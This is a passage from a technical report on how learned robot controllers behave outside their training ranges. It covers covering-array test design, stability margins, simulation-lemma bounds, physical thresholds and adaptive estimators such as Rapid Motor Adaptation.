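We can test the walking robot from the earlier sections on three factors at two levels each: payload (0 or 3 kg), friction (0.4 or 1.2) and motor strength (0.8 or 1.2 times normal). This gives eight full combinations. Each of the three pairs of factors has four combinations, which makes 12 pairwise combinations. Each test covers three of these, one per pair, so covering all 12 takes at least four tests.

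The first two columns of the array list the four combinations of payload and friction. Motor strength must then take both of its values at each payload and at each friction. If test 1 has weak motors, test 2 must have strong motors because it has the same payload, and so must test 3 because it has the same friction. Test 4 must then have weak motors.

| Test | Payload | Friction | Motor strength |
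|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 kg | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 kg | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 kg | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 kg | 1.2 | 0.8 |

These four tests cover all 12 pairs, but they omit the case most engineers would worry about, a heavy load on a slippery floor with weak motors. Starting the third column with strong motors instead gives another valid array, which includes that case. It's worth checking which version the software produced, or adding the missing case by hand.

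If only test 4 fails, neither the 3 kg load nor the weak motors alone caused the failure, because the robot carried 3 kg in test 3 and walked with weak motors in test 1. The tester can then repeat test 4 several times, changing one factor back each time.

The more factors there are, the smaller the share of all combinations that must be tested. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, 2020) gives an array of nine tests for four factors at three levels, which have 81 full combinations. Eight tests are enough to cover all pairs of 18 two-level factors, which have 262,144. For a fixed t and a fixed number of levels, the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Raising t adds many more tests, because an array for factors with *v* levels needs at least *v*ᵗ tests. With five levels, that minimum is 25 for pairs, 125 for triples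 and 625 for 4-way combinations.

Covering arrays come from software testing, where the same input usually gives the same output, but a robot may fall in one trial and walk in the next under the same conditions. Dougherty addresses this by requiring every combination to appear several times. Covering each pair of the 18 factors five times takes 27 tests, whereas running the eight-test array five times takes 40. Even five successes in a row are weak evidence, though, as shown by the calculation in the previous section.

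In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a jaywalking pedestrian. A neural network locates vehicles and people in the camera image, and a hand-written program brakes or steers. The scene had 16 parameters. Twelve had five values each: the colors and models of five other vehicles, and the colors of the pedestrian's shirt and pants. Fog was present or absent, and the starting positions of two vehicles and the pedestrian's speed had four values each. This gives 5¹² × 2 × 4³, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁰, possible combinations. A covering array of 47 tests contained all 2,562 pairs of values from different parameters.

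By the formula above, adjusted for unequal numbers of levels, 47 random tests would miss about 310 of these pairs, or 12%. With 200 random tests, the expected number missed is below one. A covering array is therefore most useful when the number of tests is limited. In a fast simulator, a few hundred random tests cover pairs almost as well.

Tuncali and colleagues compared search methods using 200 simulations per trial to look for near misses and very slow collisions, which show where safe behavior ends. Random search over all 16 parameters did worst. Running the 47 tests first and using the other 153 simulations to vary the most promising cases did better, and having an optimizer guide the variations did better still. But 200 random simulations also cover nearly every pair, so the improvement probably came from the focused search rather than pair coverage.

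### How many factors a failure involves

Pairwise tests are enough only if failures depend on pairs of factors, as they often do in ordinary software. The best-known study of this question is Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004). Tuncali and colleagues summarize the empirical work as showing that tests of 2- to 4-way combinations can find more than 90% of software failures. This makes sense because a typical bug appears when a few conditions occur together, such as one browser with one type of printer.

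There seems to be no comparable count for learned robot controllers. The closest is from *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), which simulated three systems that use machine learning to approve loans, score patients' opioid risk or direct police patrols. It used regression to estimate how much each parameter, and each pair of parameters, contributed to unfairness that built up over time. Only 10–40% of these terms had a noticeable effect, and most of the pair terms were small. In the loan system, however, one pair explained 8.7% of the variation, as much as one of its two parameters did alone.

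This is weak evidence about robots. The regression had no terms for combinations of three or more parameters, so it could not have detected their effects. It also measured effects on an average score, which hardly changes if a combination makes a robot fall once in a thousand episodes.

There is also a physical reason to expect failures that involve many factors, because a robot's balance can depend on a sum of small effects, which is unusual for a software bug. Suppose the four-legged robot falls when the average strength of its 12 motors drops below 0.93, and each motor is either normal (1.0) or weak (0.9). The robot then falls only if at least nine motors are weak. A pairwise array would include every pair of weak motors but might never include nine at once. If the tester instead treats average motor strength as a single factor, one test at a low value finds the problem. The number of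 factors in a failure therefore depends partly on how the tester defines the factors.

### Inside the box but outside the data

Another argument seems to imply that interpolation is very rare when there are many factors. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new point as interpolation only if it falls inside the *convex hull* of the training data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the data points. They argue that this almost never happens with more than 100 dimensions.

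In one experiment, about a million training images were described by numbers taken from inside a trained image-recognition network. With 10 of these numbers per image, 90% of new images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 only 1%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometric reason, which is that in high dimensions most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary. The 83% in the first table is an example of the same effect.

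For a robot, the argument would mean that a test point could have every factor inside its training range and still lie outside the hull of the values drawn in training. But this is much less of a problem for a box with 17 factors than for images. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) cites a 1992 theorem about uniform draws from a *d*-dimensional cube. The hull of the draws fills almost none of the cube until their number passes about 2.14 to the power *d*, and nearly all of it after that. For 17 factors the threshold is about 410,000, and training had 12 times as many draws. The theorem describes the limit of very large *d*, so it is only a rough guide at 17. For the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomized, the threshold is above 10³¹, far more draws than any training run will make.

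However, being outside the hull does not necessarily hurt performance. Balestriero and colleagues note that image models work well even though nearly all new images are outside the hull, so hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images fall outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as significant yet limited.

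Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects to the way Balestriero and colleagues count dimensions. He trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and small photographs, then found that he could compress the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to eight, and sometimes four, while keeping the network's accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images were inside the hull of the training images, but being inside it didn't predict accuracy well. Closeness to the training images was a better predictor, and an image inside the hull can be far from all of them.

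These experiments are about images, but closeness to the training cases is a sensible measure for robots too. By a rough calculation with 17 factors, a new random test point differs from the nearest of 5 million training draws by about an eighth of the range in a typical factor. Two random draws differ by about 40% of the range. So even the nearest training case is not very near, unless some of the factors don't matter.

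### The effective number of factors

Some factors affect the robot only through their ratio. Suppose *s* multiplies the force of every motor and *m* multiplies the mass of every part. Gravity and inertia both grow in proportion to *m*, so the motion depends only on *s*/*m*. A robot that is 30% heavier, with motors that are 30% stronger, moves exactly like the original. If both training ranges were 0.8 to 1.2, this robot would be outside both, but the policy would have trained on the same dynamics. A real payload adds mass to only one part of the robot, so the ratio only approximates its effect.

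When two factors are replaced with their ratio, training may have covered that ratio unevenly. With *s* and *m* each drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2, the ratio *s*/*m* runs from 0.67 to 1.5, but only 0.7% of draws have a ratio below 0.7. Those draws are the robots that are weakest for their weight, and they all lie near one corner of the training range. A log of the drawn values can show how often training came close to that corner.

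Kumar and colleagues used this kind of overlap between factors. Their controller compresses the 17 numbers into eight, partly because some of the 17 can change together and have the same effect on what the robot senses. They chose eight and didn't test whether six or twelve would have worked as well.

Other factors matter only in part of the training range. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) trained a model to tell apart 16 versions of the cart-and-pole task, which differed in friction, gravity, cart mass and maximum force. The model could distinguish a maximum force of 20 from one of 40 when the cart mass was 0.5 and gravity was normal, but not with larger masses and stronger gravity. The ratio of force to mass helps explain this, since doubling the force raises the ratio by 40 for a cart of mass 0.5 but only by 4 for a cart of mass 5.

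If only five of the 17 factors affected how the robot walks, coverage would no longer be a problem. Dividing each of the five into five levels gives 3,125 cells, and each cell would get about 1,600 of the 5 million draws. The nearest draw to a new test point would differ from it by about 1.5% of the range in each factor.

A tester can look for unimportant factors by varying each one across its range while drawing the others at random, or by fitting a regression as She and colleagues did. But a factor that looks unimportant within its range may still matter outside it. For example, changing friction from 1.2 to 0.8 makes little difference to the walk as long as the feet don't slip, but once they do, friction may matter more than any other factor. A tester who drops a factor from the in-range tests should therefore keep it in the tests beyond the range.

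### Withholding combinations on purpose

With 17 factors, training happens to leave more than 99.999% of the cells empty, so almost every in-range test with fresh random values falls in a cell that training never reached. A high success rate in such tests is therefore already evidence that the policy can handle new combinations of familiar values. Peng and colleagues' policy is a real-world example, since training surely never drew the exact combination of 95 values that described their real arm. But these tests can't show how a policy performs on a new pair or triple of values, because training has covered practically all of those.

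In a test of combinatorial interpolation, the experimenter deliberately leaves a combination of two or three factor values out of training, then checks whether the controller can handle it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* predicts that generalization will be easier when the factors vary together in training.

*Contextualize Me* (2022) ran such a test on the cart-and-pole task with two factors, the length of the pole and the time between control updates. It compared differently shaped training regions, including some that covered each factor separately but left out combinations of the two. One agent received information about the physics with its observations, and the other didn't. Neither coped reliably with the missing combinations. This suggests that varying one factor at a time in training may not prepare a controller for combinations, but the result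 comes from one small task and only 100,000 time steps of training, and longer training might have helped. The paper also counts a test as interpolation if any part of it is within the training distribution, so some of its "interpolation" cases would be mixed cases in this report.

Most other benchmarks use two factors and few training values, so they leave out some combinations by accident. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows what it calls a standard protocol, with 20 random settings each for training, in-range tests and out-of-range tests. If two continuous factors are each divided into five levels, 20 random settings cover on average 56% of the 25 combinations. Nearly half of the in-range tests would then use combinations that were missing from training. A low in-range score under this protocol could therefore come from missing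 combinations or from poor learning.

*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) uses a widened box, as described in the previous section, with tests that cover twice the training range of each factor. Half of the tests are therefore in range when one factor varies, but only a quarter are when two vary. As a result, methods that extrapolate poorly get a lower average with two factors.

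For the walking robot, a better experiment needs only a small change to the training program, so that it rejects every draw that combines a payload above 2 kg with friction below 0.6, and draws again. This removes one draw in 12, and training still covers payloads up to 3 kg and friction down to 0.4. The team then tests the policy on the excluded combinations, alongside a second policy trained without the exclusion. If the second policy walks and the first one falls, in several training runs of each, the missing combinations are the likely cause of the falls.

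## Why performance falls gradually or suddenly outside the range

Pen and paper are enough to solve a system with one state and one factor, and even this system can lose performance either gradually or suddenly. Let x be a robot's error, such as its tilt away from upright, and u the policy's action. In one time step the error changes from x to

$$x' = 1.2x + bu$$

Without any action, the error x grows by 20% per step, as when a tilting robot tips further. The action u is multiplied by the motor strength b, which is sampled between 0.8 and 1.2 during training. The trained policy is u = −1.2x, which cancels the error in one step when b is 1.

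### A boundary well outside the range

Putting the policy into the equation gives x' = (1.2 − 1.2b)x, so each step multiplies the error by c = 1.2 − 1.2b. An error of 1 becomes c, then c², and so on. The squared errors add up to a geometric series:

$$1 + c^2 + c^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-c^2}$$

This holds if c lies strictly between −1 and 1. Otherwise the error never dies out and the sum has no limit.

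| Motor strength | Size of c | Summed squared error | Steps until the error is below a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (edge) | 0.24 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 5 |
| 1.7 | 0.84 | 3.4 | 14 |
| 1.8 | 0.96 | 12.8 | 57 |
| 1.833 and above | 1 or more | No limit | Never |

Strong motors make the policy overcorrect. At b = 1.9, an error of 1 becomes −1.08, then 1.17, so the robot rocks further to each side until it falls.

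Inside the range, the summed error stays between 1 and 1.06, and the curve 1 + 1.44(b − 1)² fits it to within 0.4%. Outside the range, the error rises gradually at first. At b = 1.5, three-quarters of a range width past the edge, it is about 1.5 times its value at the edge. It then climbs steeply and diverges at b = 1.833, almost 1.6 widths past the edge. Extending the curve to b = 1.8 gives a summed error of 1.92, but the true value is 12.8.

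In-range errors also can't show which of two policies has the more distant boundary. The average summed error over the training range is 1.028 for u = −1.1x and 1.035 for u = −1.3x. Hardly any test within that range would distinguish the two policies, but the first fails at b = 2.0 and the second at b = 1.69.

Recording how fast the error shrinks is more informative. In this system, c is 0.24 at b = 0.8 and −0.24 at b = 1.2, and a straight line through those two points correctly puts c = −1 at b = 1.833. A real robot is not linear, so the same extrapolation could be badly off. But a robot's recovery time after a push is still worth logging, because it can increase a great deal while the success rate stays at 100%.

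### How the measure shapes the curve

Suppose a test counts as a success if the error, starting from 1, is below 0.1 after 20 steps. This requires the size of c to be below 0.891, which means a motor strength below 1.743. The success rate is 100% below that strength and zero above it. The same policy's summed error starts rising at the edge of the range, so the success threshold makes a gradual loss look sudden, as it can for the car on the hill.

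Conversely, pooling results can make a sudden drop look gradual. If the tester draws b uniformly from 1.2 to 2.0 and reports only the overall success rate, that rate is 68%. Next to 100% inside the range, this looks like a gradual decline, although no motor strength in the test had a success rate near 68%.

Unrecorded differences between robots have a similar effect. Suppose the growth factor varies uniformly between 1.0 and 1.4, instead of staying at 1.2, because some robots carry their weight higher than others. The motor strength at which a robot stops succeeding then varies from 1.58 to 1.91. The average success rate falls in a straight line between those two values, over 0.83 range widths, even though each robot fails at a single point. An operator of a thousand robots needs that average to forecast failures, but it is little help in predicting where any one robot will fail.

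Averaging over training runs also smooths the curve. Three runs that ended with gains of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 would stop succeeding at 1.90, 1.74 and 1.61, so their average success would fall by about 33 percentage points at each of those values. Random starting errors have a smaller effect. If the starting error is uniform between −1 and 1, success is 100% up to 1.743, 63% at 1.76, 23% at 1.8 and 2% at 1.9. This drop is still abrupt relative to the range, which is 0.4 wide. A tester who varies one factor at a time should therefore also keep the policy and the starting state fixed to find out whether a single policy's performance falls gradually or suddenly.

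### How the length of the test matters

At a motor strength just under 1.917, the size of c is exactly 1.1, so the error grows 6.7-fold in 20 steps and about 2 × 10⁸-fold in 200. If the robot starts with an error of 1 and falls when its error exceeds 10, it falls on step 25. A 20-step test would record no fall.

Longer tests also narrow the range of motor strengths between clear recovery and clear failure. After 20 steps, the error has shrunk below 0.1 for motor strengths up to 1.743 and has grown past 10 for those above 1.935. After 200 steps, these limits are 1.824 and 1.843, so the range between them is a tenth as wide. Performance therefore appears to fall gradually in a short test and suddenly in a long one, even with the same policy and robot.

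Random disturbances also make a fall more likely the longer the robot runs. If each step adds an independent random push to the error, the long-run variance of the error is the variance of one push multiplied by 1/(1 − c²), the same factor as before. At b = 1.8 the typical error is about 3.6 times the size of a typical push, and occasionally several pushes in a row will carry the robot past its limit. A robot with a 0.1% chance of falling in any second has a 98% chance of getting through a 20-second test, but less than a 3% chance of getting through an hour.

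### What a bound on the return can guarantee

The scalar system is easy to analyze because one number describes its behavior. A more general result from reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, bounds how much a fixed policy's return can change when the physics changes.

A robot runs the same walking policy with a payload of 3 kg or 4 kg. In each state, the probability distribution over the robot's next state is P with the 3 kg payload and P̂ with the 4 kg payload. The largest *total variation distance* between P and P̂ in any state is δ, where total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Rewards lie between 0 and R and depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ multiplies each reward once for every step before it arrives. V(s) and V̂(s) are the expected discounted returns from state s with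 the 3 kg and 4 kg payloads.

The immediate reward is the same in both cases, so it cancels when one return is subtracted from the other:

$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[V-\hat V\big] + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\hat V\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\hat V\big]\Big)$$

Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. The first term is then at most γD. In the second term, V̂ always lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so moving a share δ of the probability changes its average by at most δR/(1 − γ). Together these give D ≤ γD + γδR/(1 − γ), and solving for D gives

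$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

No return can exceed R/(1 − γ), so the bound is a fraction γδ/(1 − γ) of the highest possible return. With a common discount factor of 0.99, this fraction is 99δ. If δ is 0.5%, the policy could lose about half of the highest possible return. Once δ exceeds about 1%, the bound is larger than the highest possible return and no longer limits the loss.

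Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced part of this weakness to the proof. It lets a new share δ of the probability go wrong at every step, until more than all of it has gone wrong. They instead tracked how much the two distributions still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. As a share of the highest possible return, their bound is

$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}$$

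With γ = 0.99, this gives 9% for δ = 0.1%, 50% for δ = 1% and 83% for δ = 5%. Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this bound exactly, so no better bound is possible from δ and γ alone. In their case, one state gives full reward forever under the original physics, but under the new physics each step has a probability δ of moving permanently to a state with no reward. A robot that cannot get up after a fall is similar. If a heavier load adds a 1% chance of falling to each step, the robot stays up for about 100 steps on average.

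*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) restates the older bound and cites this work to claim that the bound's dependence on horizon and error is tight. The claim holds for small δ, where the two bounds nearly coincide, but the older bound is far too loose for large δ.

A version of the bound in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest δ with an average over the states and actions that the policy encounters. This suits factors such as friction, which has no effect in steps where no foot slips. However, its constant is twice as large, so with γ = 0.99 the bound becomes uninformative once the average distance exceeds 0.5%.

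Deterministic physics makes all these bounds nearly useless. From x = 1, the scalar policy reaches exactly 0 if b is 1 and −0.012 if b is 1.01. These outcomes are very close, but as probability distributions they don't overlap, so δ is 1. Adding noise to the next state creates some overlap, but bringing δ down to 1% would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.48. Contact can produce larger differences. If a foot lands one time step earlier with a heavier load, it has already stopped in that simulation while it is still moving fast in the other, and only very large noise would make the two outcomes overlap much.

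### The case for smoothness

Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to move, so it is only 0.012 in the scalar example. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) used this distance to argue that small changes in physics should cause small changes in return when the physics, rewards and policy are smooth.

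Their bound on the change in return is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, so it guarantees that performance falls gradually. But it applies only if the discount factor is below 1/(P(1 + K)), where P is the most the physics can amplify a difference in state or action, and K is the most the policy can amplify a difference in state. For the scalar system near its training range, with differences in state and action added together, this limit is 1/(1.2 × 2.2), or 0.38. With a discount factor that small, rewards after the first few steps barely count. The condition is this strict because it is derived as if the policy could only amplify errors, when the policy actually cancels them.

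They then used smoothness to improve training. The *Bellman equation*, which many training methods solve approximately, sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Their *context-enhanced Bellman equation* replaces the physics and rewards at an untried setting with a linear approximation around the training setting. In practice, the program shifts the next state and reward of a recorded step. For example, when b is 1, an error of 1 and an action of −0.5 lead to an error of 0.7. The next error falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in b, so the program estimates 0.65 for b = 1.1 without simulating that setting.

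For smooth physics, and under a similar condition on the discount factor, they proved that the error in the estimated values grows with the square of the distance from the training setting, so doubling the distance raises the error bound at most about fourfold. They checked this on a small grid where an agent had a 10% chance of slipping sideways at the training setting, and the measured errors grew roughly with the square of the distance. Their theorem for random transitions would require a discount factor below 0.25 there, but the test used 0.9, so the squared pattern evidently extends beyond the conditions of the proof.

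On larger tasks, Chapman and colleagues compared three methods: ordinary training at a single setting, training at a single setting with the shifted steps, and local domain randomization, which simulates nearby settings directly. They trained ten policies for each. On a pendulum with a target position, the shifted steps and local randomization both beat ordinary training as gravity and the target torque varied. At high target torques, the shifted steps did much better than randomization. A simulated cheetah trained with either of these two methods ran nearly as well at target speeds from 0 to 2 as at its training speed, while one trained the ordinary way lost performance within that range. Above 2.6, ordinary training did best. On a four-legged ant, the shifted steps and local randomization performed mostly alike, but the shifted steps did worse for some directions.

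The cheetah and ant results are weaker evidence about physical factors than they look, because both tasks varied only the goal, a target speed or direction, which changes the reward but not masses or friction. The pendulum task varied the physics but involved no contacts. All the policies also received the varied setting as an input, and most robots can't measure such settings directly.

A policy can also be unstable even when the physics is smooth. In the scalar system, the next state is exactly linear in b, so the shifted steps would be exact at any motor strength, including those above 1.833, where u = −1.2x fails. The shifted steps would help a training program find a different policy for those strengths, but they would not make the old policy stable.

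### Stability margins with full and partial measurement

Control engineers have asked for decades how far the physics can change before a controller becomes unstable. They have an exact guarantee for one important class, the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR). An LQR controls a linear system by making each action a fixed linear function of the full state, chosen to minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and squared actions. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which motor strength can change before the system becomes unstable. The *phase margin* is how much lag the system can tolerate before becoming unstable, measured as an angle within one cycle of oscillation.

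*Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) explains that every continuous-time LQR tolerates motors from half their assumed strength to arbitrarily strong. It also tolerates 60 degrees of phase lag. Aircraft designers still use this result. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compared an LQR design with another type of controller for an aircraft that rocks from side to side. Both had equally large margins in the condition tested, but only the LQR margins are guaranteed in every other flight condition.

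A robot's controller acts at fixed intervals, so each correction runs for a full step before the policy can respond. This is why the scalar system's policy fails when the motors are 83% too strong, even though it is also an LQR (one with no penalty on actions). Postlethwaite (2000), in the email *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, notes that the margins approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate rises. But no minimum margin holds for all discrete-time systems. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-state example in which the upper margin is less than 2√σ, where σ is the weight on squared actions. With σ = 0.0001, motors 2% too strong make the system unstable.

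The guarantee disappears even in continuous time when the controller can't measure the full state. An *LQG controller* combines an LQR with a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the state from noisy measurements and a model of the physics. In 1978 John Doyle constructed a two-state system in which motors more than 6.25% too strong make an LQG controller unstable, whatever weights the designer chooses. This gain margin shrinks toward zero as the designer puts more weight on errors or assumes larger disturbances. The filter predicts the effect of each action from the motor strength in its model. When the real motors are stronger, the estimate is wrong and the controller corrects for an error that the robot doesn't have.

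Doyle's result means LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin, but a particular one can still be robust. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates how much model error is tolerable, which depends on the system. Lee and colleagues call their own version of Doyle's example contrived, but the problem also occurs in practice. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin.

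Learned policies can have the same weakness. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) searched for a policy on a discrete-time version of Doyle's system using only the reward, with no explicit state estimator. The best policy scored 8.3% worse than the optimal controller and became unstable if the motors were more than 1.1% too strong or 3.7% too weak. The optimal controller was more fragile and became unstable if the motors were more than 0.07% too strong.

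They then randomized motor strength during training, by up to 40% in either direction. On this system, wider ranges gave larger margins, as engineers hope, but worse performance. Stronger random disturbances make the margins smaller in this example, so they would not have been a substitute for randomizing motor strength.

In their other example, a simplified flexible aircraft, policies with similar training scores differed widely in how much change they could tolerate. Twenty-five training runs without randomization produced policies with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the optimum of 0.0072, but a margin that covers changes in both strength and lag ranged from 1.3% to 31%.

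Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, point out that the average cost over the training range is infinite if the controller is unstable over any part of the range that has nonzero probability. Minimizing that cost therefore yields a controller that is stable almost everywhere in the range. The usual training of walking robots doesn't guarantee this, because episodes are finite and a fall reduces the reward by only a limited amount. Even in the linear case, Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that a controller trained over a wide range does very badly near the true parameters while doing well elsewhere. Outside the range, stability depends on how much margin remains at the edge.

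### Friction, torque limits and delay

Some thresholds come from physics. A foot holds its place as long as the ratio of horizontal to vertical force on it stays below the friction coefficient. If the walking robot, trained with friction of 0.4 to 1.2, has a gait that needs a ratio of 0.35, its feet never slip in training but do slip at a friction of 0.25. The threshold, 0.35, is below the training range by only a sixteenth of the range's width.

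The linear approximation behind the context-enhanced Bellman equation fails here. As long as the foot doesn't slip, a small change in friction has no effect on the next state, so the approximation predicts that the robot will walk normally at a friction coefficient of 0.25.

Variation between steps softens the threshold only a little. If the required ratio averages 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.015, about 0.04% of steps slip at a friction of 0.4. That share rises to 9% at 0.37, 50% at 0.35 and 91% at 0.33. The gait matters more than this variation. If the leg pushes straight along its own length, a ratio of 0.35 corresponds to a leg about 19 degrees from vertical, and 0.25 to about 14 degrees, so a policy with shorter steps could still walk at a friction where this one slips.

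Torque limits also have no effect until the robot reaches them. A hypothetical 12 kg robot might carry 3 kg with its knee motors peaking at 80% of their limit. If peak torque is proportional to total weight, the motors reach their limit at a payload of 6.75 kg. A drained battery that reduces the available torque by 15% lowers this to about 3.9 kg. A factor that the tester was not varying can therefore greatly change the payload at which the robot fails.

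With a torque limit, recovery also depends on the size of the disturbance. If the action in the scalar system must stay between -1 and 1, full effort reduces an error only when the error is below 5b. With half-strength motors, the policy still removes 40% of a small error at each step, but no policy can recover from an error above 2.5. The robot would therefore appear to cope well with weak motors in tests that used only small pushes.

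Delay can make a policy fail even inside its training range. If the action in the scalar system arrives one step late, the next error is 1.2 times the current error minus 1.2b times the previous one. The error then dies out only if b is between 0.167 and 0.833. The upper boundary was 1.833 without the delay, so the policy now fails in more than nine-tenths of its training range. The task is still possible, since a gain of 0.6 would keep the delayed system stable throughout the range, though it would correct errors more slowly.

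The phase margin roughly indicates how much delay a real controller tolerates. A margin of 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle, or 83 milliseconds if the critical oscillation has two cycles per second but only 17 milliseconds at ten. A policy that reacts quickly may therefore perform better in a simulator without delay but fail sooner on a robot with delay.

A tester can look for some of these thresholds without leaving the training range by logging the highest force ratio at the feet and the highest torque at each joint, which show how much margin is left at the edge. In the examples above, a force ratio of 0.35 would have indicated that a friction of 0.25 was too low, and a peak torque of 80% would have indicated a payload limit near 6.75 kg. To find the threshold for delay, the tester can increase the delay in the simulator one time step at a time, keeping every other factor inside its range,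 until the robot falls.

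## Testing controllers that estimate the physics as they run

The policy u = −1.2x in the previous section responds to an error in the same way whatever the motor strength, so it overcorrects when the motors are too strong. An adaptive policy can avoid this, because the robot's own movement reveals how strong the motors are. The next error is x' = 1.2x + bu, so a controller that has recorded x, u and x' can solve for b:

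$$\hat b = \frac{x'-1.2x}{u}$$

From the second step on, the controller can apply u = −1.2x/b̂ and cancel the error at any motor strength. No formula this simple exists for a walking robot, so engineers train a neural network to make the estimate.

### How the estimate is made

Kumar and colleagues call their method Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA). Later work, including a study of the TRON 1 biped, still uses it as a baseline. Training has two phases, both in simulation.

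In the first phase, a network called the encoder receives the true values of all 17 parameters and compresses them into eight numbers. The policy receives these eight numbers, the joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt, the foot contacts and its own previous action. It returns a target angle for each of the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the eight numbers come to describe how the robot should walk rather than the parameters themselves.

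A real robot can't supply the true parameters, so the second phase trains another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the encoder's eight output numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. In simulation, the encoder's output is available as a target, so this is ordinary supervised learning on the squared difference. The simulated robot walks with the module's own estimates during this phase, although they are poor at first. If the robot always walked with correct estimates, the module would learn only from smooth walking and might fail as soon as the robot stumbled.

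On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the policy uses the latest estimate to act 100 times a second. Neither network learns further.

Later methods don't need the true parameters even in training. In DALI, by Röder and colleagues, one network compresses recent history into eight numbers, and a second network uses them to predict the next observation. If gravity changes how a ball swings, the eight numbers have to reflect gravity for the prediction to be accurate. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* argues that such an estimate contains more than the policy needs, and trains the estimator on the policy's training signal instead.

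*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* reports a seemingly contrary result. Its estimator feeds a hypernetwork, which generates some of the weights of other networks. When the policy's training signal could change the hypernetwork, returns fell almost to zero. But the network that predicts the next state also uses these generated weights, so the two results don't directly conflict.

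### What can happen when the true value is out of range

None of these estimators trains on out-of-range physics. The scalar system shows what different mistakes would cost. If the motor strength is b and the controller's estimate is b̂, each step multiplies the error by

$$c = 1.2\left(1-\frac{b}{\hat b}\right)$$

The fixed policy is the special case in which b̂ is always 1. As before, the error decays to zero only if c is strictly between −1 and 1. The training range for b is 0.8 to 1.2, and the table gives c for motors at the upper edge of that range and beyond it.

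| Motor strength | Fixed policy | Estimate stuck at 1.2 | Estimate wrongly at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (edge) | −0.24 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 1.5 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −1.05 |
| 1.8 | −0.96 | −0.60 | −1.50 |
| 2.0 | −1.20 | −0.80 | −1.80 |
| 2.2 | −1.44 | −1.00 | −2.10 |

An estimate may *saturate*, meaning it stays at the value for the edge of the training range however far outside the true value lies. Even an estimate stuck at 1.2 moves the failure boundary out from 1.833 to 2.2 (from 1.6 to 2.5 range widths past the edge), because the action for the strongest motors seen in training is closer to the right one than the action for average motors.

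An estimate may also become arbitrary. If unfamiliar movements happen to produce an estimate of 0.8, the controller pushes harder when it should push less, and the system becomes unstable once motor strength reaches about 1.47, where the fixed policy still works. An adaptive policy can therefore fail closer to the training range than a fixed one, even if it performs better everywhere inside that range.

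Alternatively, the estimate may match an in-range condition that calls for similar action. Kumar and colleagues' robot weighs about 12 kg and was trained with payloads up to 6 kg and motor strengths down to 0.9 of normal. With an 8 kg payload and normal motors, it must move 20 kg per unit of motor strength. With a 6 kg payload and motors at 0.9, the load is 18/0.9, which is also 20 kg per unit. If the estimator's output corresponded to a 6 kg payload and weak motors, it would be wrong about both, but the policy's response would be roughly right.

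Finally, the estimate may keep following the true value past the edge of the training range. In the scalar system this solves the problem, because the formula −1.2x/b̂ is right for any b̂. A trained policy network has no such formula and never received an estimate corresponding to 9 kg in training, so an accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a good action.

### RMA beyond its training ranges

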